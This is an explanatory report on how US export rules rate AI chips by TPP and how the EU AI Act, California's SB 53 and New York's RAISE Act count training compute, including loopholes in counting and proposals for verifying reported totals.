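The policy then loosened for much stronger chips. According to the law firm Pillsbury, President Trump announced on 8 December that NVIDIA could sell the H200 and AMD could sell the MI325X to China in exchange for a 25 percent fee to the government. The H200 has 6.7 times the H20's TPP.

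The Bureau of Industry and Security carried this out through its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect on 15 January 2026. The rule applies to chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s. These chips still need a licence, but if the exporter meets further conditions, officials review the application case by case instead of with a presumption of denial.

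The limits closely follow the two products. Introl's *BIS Reverses Course* gives the MI325X a TPP of 20,800, which is 1 percent below the TPP limit, and a memory bandwidth of 6,000 GB/s. Newer chips far exceed both limits. NVIDIA's Rubin has a TPP of 140,000 and a bandwidth of 19,200 GB/s, nearly seven times the TPP limit and three times the bandwidth limit.

Under the 2022 rule, a chip was exempt if it was below either limit, so slower links were enough to exempt the A800. To qualify for the new policy, a chip has to be below both limits. A chip with low arithmetic throughput and very fast memory, the direction NVIDIA took with the H20, would now exceed the bandwidth limit.

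Another condition makes it harder to design chips specifically to fit the policy. The total TPP of a product's exports to China can't exceed half the total TPP of that product the company has shipped to US customers. A chip made only for China has no US customers, so its allowance would be zero. The limit on quantity also helps because a buyer with enough slow chips can still assemble a great deal of computing power, which no rating of a single chip can address.

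The exporter must also report the chip's link speed, memory capacity and power consumption, though the rule doesn't limit them. Before each shipment, an independent US laboratory must test a sample and confirm that the chips don't exceed the figures in the application. The laboratory can't have a financial stake in the sale beyond its fee.

TPP was still central to the system in the second half of 2026. Under the regulations as of 26 August, reproduced by CustomsMobile, licence applicants must add up the TPP of every chip in each item they want to export.

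### A formula or a test

An exporter and an official will calculate the same TPP from a chip's design, but a benchmark would be closer to what the buyer cares about. It would have shown how well the H20 runs models, which TPP did not. It might also have been fairer to AMD, whose MI325X has a TPP 31 percent higher than the H200's but only matched the H200 at adapting a language model in the 2025 MLPerf results.

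A benchmark score also depends on software. When the Commerce Department's advisers considered Linpack in 2000, they warned that a different operating system would change the result, and that exporters often wouldn't know which operating system the buyer would use. Some industry representatives told GAO that computer makers would never agree on a benchmark, and that designers would find ways around whichever one the government chose.

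Export control would make that problem worse, because it reverses the usual incentive to tune software for a high score. An exporter who needed a low score could submit the chip with mediocre software, and the customer could write better software after delivery. The difference could be large, since NVIDIA once doubled its MLPerf throughput on unchanged hardware. A peak rating predicts speed poorly, but it is a good basis for a restriction because it is an upper limit that no later software can raise, and officials need to know the most a buyer could eventually get out of the chip.

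Real workloads are better used to decide which specifications to limit, and where to set the limits. Officials did this in 2006, when they used benchmark results to set the weights in APP. They could now do something similar by applying the roofline model to figures that exporters already have to report. At two operations per byte, which is typical of serving one user, an H20 can reach 8 trillion operations per second and an H100 can reach 6.7 trillion. At 600 operations per byte, the H20 can reach 296 trillion and the H100 1,979 trillion. Limits at both points would have covered the H20 in 2023, and better software could not have invalidated them.

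The 2006 Federal Register notice says officials had considered including memory and link speeds, but found that such formulas raised problems of definition or required more of the vendors' confidential data. Most AI chips' data sheets now include that data, but the problems of definition remain. The 2026 rule counts only bandwidth to DRAM, the type of memory that normally sits on separate chips beside the processor. Groq's chip keeps its memory on the processor itself, so none of its 150,000 GB/s of memory bandwidth counts, even though it is 23 times the limit. A designer who wanted to run models quickly within the present limits could start by putting memory on the processor.

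## What training-compute thresholds count as an operation

Export officials rate a chip by its peak performance, while AI regulators want to know how much arithmetic a developer has put into one model. A developer whose total passes a compute threshold takes on legal duties. Calculating that total requires knowing which operations count, and lawmakers have mostly not specified which ones do.

### The legal wording

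| Rule | Threshold | Operations named | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | more than 10²⁵ | floating-point | in force |
| US Executive Order 14110, any model | more than 10²⁶ | integer or floating-point | revoked January 2025 |
| Same order, models trained mainly on biological sequences | more than 10²³ | integer or floating-point | revoked January 2025 |
| Same order, computing clusters | 10²⁰ per second | integer or floating-point | revoked January 2025 |
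| California's SB 53 | more than 10²⁶ | integer or floating-point | signed September 2025 |
| New York's RAISE Act | more than 10²⁶ | integer or floating-point | amended version signed March 2026 |

Under Article 51 of the EU AI Act, officials presume that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP). The Act then classifies it as a model "with systemic risk", and its provider has to assess and reduce that risk. Article 3 defines a floating-point operation as "any mathematical operation or assignment involving floating-point numbers". The definition gives no bit width, so a 4-bit operation counts as much as a 64-bit one.

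The word "assignment" is odd. In programming, it means storing a value in a variable. If storing each running total counted as an operation, a multiply-accumulate would be three operations instead of two, and every compute total would rise by half. Nobody, including the Commission, seems to count this way.

Read literally, the definition also leaves out integers, so a developer who trained a model entirely in 8-bit integers would have done no floating-point operations. That argument would be weaker for narrow formats in which a block of numbers shares one scale factor, because the definition describes a floating-point number as an integer scaled by an exponent. The American rules avoid the problem by naming both integer and floating-point operations.

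California's SB 53 applies to models trained on a broad data set and designed for general use. According to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), the training-compute total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes. The strictest duties fall on developers with revenues above $500 million. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) notes that the definitions are to be updated annually. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has nearly the same wording. It also covers a developer who has only started training and intends to pass the threshold, so the developer has to estimate the total in advance.

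Neither state's definition gives a bit width or says whether a multiply-accumulate is one operation or two. A developer whose total is 1.4 × 10²⁶ operations by the usual convention, which counts two, could claim 0.7 × 10²⁶ because the chip executes each multiply-accumulate as one instruction. A court would probably follow the industry's convention, but the one-line formula for TPP covers both bit width and how to count a multiply-accumulate.

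The first version of New York's law covered a model only if its training took more than 10²⁶ operations and also cost more than $100 million in computing, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. On NVIDIA's H100 at 40 percent utilization in 16-bit numbers, 10²⁶ operations take about 70 million chip-hours, so a developer would have reached both limits together if each chip rented for $1.42 an hour. The rent would have to be $50 an hour on NVIDIA's Rubin in 4-bit numbers, which needs only about 2 million chip-hours. The cost test would therefore have exempted more and more models as chips improved. Legislators dropped it when they matched the law to California's, in amendments the governor signed on 27 March 2026, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

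The federal government had set the precedent with Executive Order 14110 in October 2023. President Trump rescinded it on 20 January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Executive Order 14409, issued in 2026, created a category of "covered frontier models" for voluntary national-security oversight, without requiring a licence.

The 2023 order required companies to report any cluster with fast links between its machines and a theoretical maximum of 10²⁰ operations per second "for training AI". Data Center Dynamics' *Biden AI executive order says companies will have to report large compute* pointed out that the order left the precision of those operations unclear. The number of chips needed to reach the threshold depends heavily on that precision. By NVIDIA's listed dense rates, it would take 25,000 Rubins in 16-bit numbers,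 fewer than 2,900 in 4-bit numbers, and three million in 64-bit numbers.

### One training run, counted two ways

In its guidelines for providers of general-purpose models, the European Commission (2025) describes two ways to estimate training compute. One starts from the model and the other from the hardware.

For the first, suppose a developer trains a language model with 400 billion parameters, or weights, on 15 trillion tokens of text. To process a token, the model uses each weight in one multiply-accumulate, which is two operations. This is the forward pass. The program then works backwards through the network to find out how each weight should change. The backward pass takes two multiply-accumulates per weight, one to carry the error back to the previous layer and one to calculate the weight's own correction. That adds four operations, for a total of six:

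$$C \approx 6 \times P \times D = 6 \times (4 \times 10^{11}) \times (1.5 \times 10^{13}) = 3.6 \times 10^{25}\ \text{FLOP}.$$

$P$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens. The second method multiplies the number of chips by the time in seconds, the peak rate and the utilization. If the developer used 16,000 H100s for 66 days at 40 percent of their 16-bit peak, the total is

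$$16{,}000 \times (5.70 \times 10^{6}) \times (9.89 \times 10^{14}) \times 0.40 \approx 3.6 \times 10^{25}\ \text{FLOP}.$$

The run is well over the EU threshold and at about a third of the American one.

This agreement doesn't confirm much, because engineers usually calculate a training run's utilization from the first formula, and putting that figure into the second formula just gives back the first answer. The hardware method is an independent check only if the developer measures utilization some other way. If the developer guesses it, the result can be badly wrong.

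In one of its examples, the Commission estimates that a language model with a billion parameters took 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP to train, based on 370,000 hours on H100s and an assumed utilization of 50 percent. By the first formula, the model would have needed about 108 trillion training tokens to reach that total. The largest data set among the other examples has 36 trillion. Even with that many tokens, the model would have needed only 2.2 × 10²³ FLOP, which corresponds to a utilization of 16 percent. This suggests that either the chips ran far below the assumed rate or they spent much of their time on work that the first formula leaves out.

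The first formula holds only for "dense" models, which use every weight for every token. Many newer models consist of blocks called experts and send each token through only a few of them. If a model has a trillion weights but uses 50 billion for each token, putting the full trillion into the formula overstates the total twentyfold. The Commission therefore also gives a more general formula, which multiplies the number of passes by the operations in each pass.

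Long documents cause a subtler error. A language model also compares each token with the earlier ones in its context, the text it can take into account at once, and these comparisons don't use any weights. In a standard design with $\ell$ layers of width $d$, there are about $12\ell d^2$ weights. A forward pass then takes $24\ell d^2$ operations per token for the weights and about $2\ell n d$ for the comparisons, where $n$ is the length of the context. The ratio is

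$$\frac{2\ell n d}{24\ell d^2} = \frac{n}{12d}.$$

With a width of 16,384, which suits a model of this size, the comparisons add 4 percent for a context of 8,192 tokens but 67 percent for one of 131,072. The simple formula is therefore accurate when the width is much greater than a twelfth of the context length. A footnote in the guidelines uses the number of parameters in place of the width. That looks like a mistake, because any large language model has far more parameters than a twelfth of its context length. The mistake probably has little effect, since developers usually train on long contexts only briefly.

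### The same chips at half the bit width

An H100 does twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones. If the developer trains the same model on the same text in 8-bit numbers, at the same utilization, the run takes 33 days instead of 66. The total stays at 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations, because the number of multiplications hasn't changed.

If the developer keeps the chips running for the full 66 days, on more text or with a larger model, the total doubles to 7.2 × 10²⁵. If the chips doubled their rate again for 4-bit numbers, an installation of the same size would reach 1.44 × 10²⁶ in the same 66 days, and the developer would pass the American thresholds. If lawmakers weighted operations by bit width, as TPP does, the total for 66 days would be the same in all three formats.

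Equal counting is still the better choice for a law about models, and the Commission tells providers to count all operations equally, "independently of floating-point precision". If a model learns as much from each token in 8-bit numbers as in 16-bit ones, the two runs produce equally capable models, yet a weighted count would count the 8-bit run as half the compute. This argument fails if coarser numbers slow learning, because the developer then needs extra operations to produce the same model. It also doesn't apply to a threshold for clusters, which describes hardware before anyone has trained anything on it.

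### What the Commission includes

For a model that may pass the 10²⁵ threshold, providers must add up all the computing that contributes to its capabilities before release. This covers the main training run, later fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data, which is training text written by a model. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, the computing used to generate all 100 counts, because the developer needed them to find the ten. By the same reasoning, all of a model's attempts during reinforcement learning should count, including the failed ones. If a developer builds a model by merging the weights of other models, the computing used to train those models counts too.

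Generating text takes only forward passes, or two operations per weight for each token. If the 400-billion-parameter model wrote 10 trillion tokens for its successor, that would add

$$2 \times (4 \times 10^{11}) \times 10^{13} = 8 \times 10^{24}\ \text{FLOP},$$

nearly the whole EU threshold, even if the developer threw nine tenths of the text away.

Providers can leave out publicly available synthetic data, safety tests, and research that helped only because people learned something from it. They can also leave out the training of reward models, which score another model's answers during reinforcement learning.

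The most important exclusion applies to distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a large one. The large model's training doesn't count toward the small model's total. Suppose the 400-billion-parameter model generates 2 trillion private tokens and a new 20-billion-parameter model trains on them. Generating the tokens takes 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP and training the new model takes 2.4 × 10²³. The total is less than a fifth of the threshold, even though the small model owes much of its ability to a training run of 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Without the exclusion, a tiny model distilled from a very large one would always exceed the threshold, which would be absurd.

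Recomputed activations don't count either. Activations are the intermediate results of the forward pass, which the program needs again in the backward pass. Storing them all takes a lot of memory, so developers often discard some and calculate them again. In the extreme case, the program repeats the whole forward pass and does eight operations per weight and token instead of six. In the example run, the chips would then do 4.8 × 10²⁵ operations, but the developer would report 3.6 × 10²⁵. A developer who uses the hardware method therefore has to use a utilization of 40 percent, even though the chips' counters would show 53 percent.

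The guidelines don't mention multiplications by zero that the hardware skips. The simple formula counts every weight, including the zeros. In the hardware method, a developer would double an H100's total by combining NVIDIA's sparse peak with a utilization measured against the dense peak. Officials could prevent this by requiring dense rates, as the export rules do.

The Commission accepts any method if the provider believes the result is accurate to within 30 percent of the reported figure. A provider that reports 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP may have used up to 1.17 × 10²⁵, which is over the threshold. Only a reported figure below about 7.7 × 10²⁴ rules that out. Providers must also document their assumptions.

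Thirty percent sounds generous, but it is easy to miss. Suppose half of a run's operations are in 16-bit numbers and half in 8-bit numbers, as is common when some steps need more precision. On H100s the correct peak for the mixture is

$$\frac{1}{0.5/989 + 0.5/1{,}979} \approx 1{,}319\ \text{TFLOP/s}.$$

A developer who assumed the 16-bit peak for the whole run would underreport compute by 25 percent, and one who assumed the 8-bit peak would overreport it by 50 percent. Each error would be 33 percent of the reported figure.

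These guidelines date from July 2025, and BioDiritto's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for providers* (2025) records that the European Commission formally enacted them that November. They aren't legally binding, but the Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* states that they will guide enforcement. The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026, but Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) lists no change to the 10²⁵ threshold.

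Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine companies up to 3 percent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It may not do so often. According to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, officials plan to rely mainly on technical discussions with companies and use formal powers when those fail.

### Why useless hardware doesn't count

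One adder chip does 4 × 10¹⁶ additions per second, so a thousand of them would do 10²⁶ in 29 days. The Bitcoin network does that many operations about every half minute, but neither the chips nor the network would trigger any of these laws.

New York's definition covers a "foundation model" that a developer trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Such a model has to be trained on broad data, designed for general use and adaptable to many tasks. The adder chip trains nothing, so its additions don't belong to any model's total. They also wouldn't count in the EU, because its threshold is in floating-point operations and these are integer additions. Like benchmark designers, lawmakers have in effect named a task before counting operations.

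Training-compute thresholds don't include a quality target, whereas a run in the MLPerf Training benchmark counts only if the model reaches a fixed level of quality. A developer who wastes half of a training run on bad data therefore gets the same total as one who makes good use of a run of the same size. The EU allows for this by letting providers argue that a model above the threshold doesn't pose a systemic risk.

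The 2023 order's rule for clusters was more vulnerable to misleading operation counts because it applied to hardware. Linking 2,500 adder chips would have reached the rule's threshold of 10²⁰ raw integer operations per second, and only the phrase "for training AI" excluded them.

### When an operation is a matter of convention

The laws assume that training consists of operations somebody can count. That is true of GPUs, but some experimental hardware works differently.

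An analog chip can multiply by passing currents through a grid of elements and add the products by joining the wires. A 256 by 256 grid does the work of 65,536 multiply-accumulates in one step. The usual convention counts each multiply-accumulate as two operations, which gives 131,072. The whole step could also be counted as one physical operation. Under a threshold that counts only integer or floating-point operations, it could count as none, because a current is neither an integer nor a floating-point number.

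Neuromorphic chips imitate nerve cells. Each unit sends a pulse only when its input is strong enough, and a connection does an addition only when a pulse arrives. If 5 percent of the units fire at each step, the chip does about one addition for every 20 connections. An ordinary chip simulating the same network without skipping inactive connections would do 20 multiply-accumulates, or 40 operations, for those 20 connections.

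Multiplication-free models run on ordinary chips but restrict each weight to −1, 0 or 1. The chip then only has to add a number, subtract it or skip it. If a third of the weights are zero, each weight takes an average of two thirds of an operation instead of two. In the example run, that would apply to the forward pass and to carrying the error back, but not to calculating the corrections to the weights, which still requires ordinary multiplication. The total would fall from 3.6 × 10²⁵ to

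$$(0.4 + 0.4 + 1.2) \times 10^{25} = 2.0 \times 10^{25}.$$

A developer with a somewhat smaller model could get below the EU threshold this way. A chip could also replace arithmetic with tables of stored results, which would leave almost no operations to count. The EU's word "assignment" might cover these lookups, since copying a floating-point number out of a table is arguably an assignment.

Regulators could solve most of this by counting the operations that the same training would take on an ordinary chip. The builders of the GRAPE machines did something similar when they counted each calculation of the force between two stars as 38 operations. The Commission's first method comes close, because it is based on the model's design rather than the hardware. But an equivalent count depends on which program is used as the standard, so regulators would have to choose a standard program for each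 kind of model.

As a fallback, the AI Act also lets the Commission classify a model as one with systemic risk by weighing several criteria, which artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces from Annex XIII. One is the amount of computation, "measured in floating point operations or indicated by" other variables such as cost, time and energy. These variables can be measured on any hardware, but they would understate training done on the most efficient machines. At 700 watts per chip, the example run uses about 18 million kilowatt-hours. If an analog machine could train the same model with a hundredth of the energy, its energy use would make the project look much smaller. For now this risk is mostly theoretical, since current photonic processors are far too small to train a large language model.

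### Is compute a good proxy for risk?

Even a perfect count would measure only how much arithmetic went into a model. The computer scientist Sara Hooker argued in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that this is a poor guide to how dangerous the model is. Small models now regularly outperform larger ones from a few years earlier because developers have better data and training methods. Changes made after training, such as giving a model tools or more time to work through a problem, can also improve it a lot while adding little or nothing to its training compute. Hooker concluded that lawmakers had no good scientific basis for the thresholds they chose.

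Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler replied to objections of this kind in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). They accept that compute is a crude proxy and would use it only as a first filter, to pick out models for closer scrutiny. Regulators would then test those models' capabilities before deciding which safeguards to require. Compute suits the first step because more of it generally produces more capable models, and because a developer can estimate it before training begins, when there is no model to test.

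The disagreement is mostly about the models that a filter misses. The developer of a harmless model above the threshold has to do some paperwork and testing, but a dangerous model below it may get no scrutiny. The distilled model that used less than a fifth of the EU threshold's compute shows how that could happen. California's legislators conceded in the law's own findings, quoted in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53* (2025), that models "behind the frontier may pose significant catastrophic risk" in the future and that new legislation may be needed.

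Fixed thresholds also become outdated quickly. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that the training compute of leading models has doubled about every six months. At that rate, leading models go from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ operations in 20 months, and a threshold meant for a handful of models soon covers many ordinary ones. Ansari notes a proposal to raise the EU threshold to 10²⁶. That would exempt the ordinary models but miss more of the small, capable ones that Hooker worries about.

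Heim and Koessler's argument is the stronger one as long as regulators treat the threshold as a filter. The EU comes closest to doing so, because providers can contest the presumption and the Commission can add models below the threshold. Executive Order 14110 also allowed for differences between fields by setting its threshold for biological models a thousand times lower than its general one.

### Who checks the count

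Ansari found that the EU, the US and the UK all rely on developers to report their own training compute. None has an independent technical way to check that a reported total is accurate or that a developer has disclosed every training run.

Cloud companies' billing records are the easiest place to start, since they already show how many chips a customer used and for how long. The example run would appear as about 25 million chip-hours. At the 16-bit peak, those chips could have done at most 9.0 × 10²⁵ operations, so an American regulator would know that the developer had stayed below 10²⁶. At the 8-bit peak, the maximum would be 1.8 × 10²⁶, and the records alone could not show whether the run had stayed below the threshold. The records also don't cover developers who own their chips or split a run between several cloud companies.

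A counter on the chip could in principle measure utilization, which would otherwise be estimated. H100s already have counters for floating-point operations, instructions and memory traffic, but NVIDIA built them to help programmers find faults. Ansari considers them the weakest option against someone determined to cheat, because software can access them through the chip's firmware.

Others have proposed sturdier designs. One scatters small security circuits across the chip, each of which blocks essential functions once the owner has used up a licensed allowance. Ten thousand of these circuits, at 40,000 transistors each, would take up about half a percent of an H100's transistors. Another puts a separate processor in a tamper-proof enclosure to monitor everything entering or leaving the AI chip. This design would be easier to protect, but nobody has yet worked out how much it would slow the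 chip down.

Ansari rates on-chip counting as "requires R&D", the second-lowest of four levels of readiness, because no working prototype exists. He cites an estimate that chip makers would need 18 months to four years to develop it, and that enough of the new chips would reach data centres four years after that. Work that began in 2026 would therefore become useful between 2031 and 2034.

A working counter would also have the adder chip's problem, because it would record how many operations a chip did but not what they were for, which is what the law depends on. Recomputed activations, safety tests and failed experiments would all raise the count, though the Commission excludes them. Software that classifies a chip's work could help. In one study it identified AI training with 95 percent accuracy across ten types of model, but nobody has systematically tested it on developers who try to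 disguise their work.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reviews eight proposals for international agreements on AI. Four include checks built into the chip. Three include a more direct method, in which inspectors rerun parts of a declared training run and compare the results. Rerunning shows what the operations were for, which a counter cannot do. However, it works only on declared runs.

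Koopmanschap and Barten expect that as thresholds are lowered, the search for hidden data centres will be the first part of any agreement to fail. Satellites can reliably find sites that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough to run roughly 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. A site of that size, running at 40 percent utilization with 16-bit numbers, would pass the EU threshold in 29 days and the American ones in less than ten months. With 8-bit numbers, it would take half as long.
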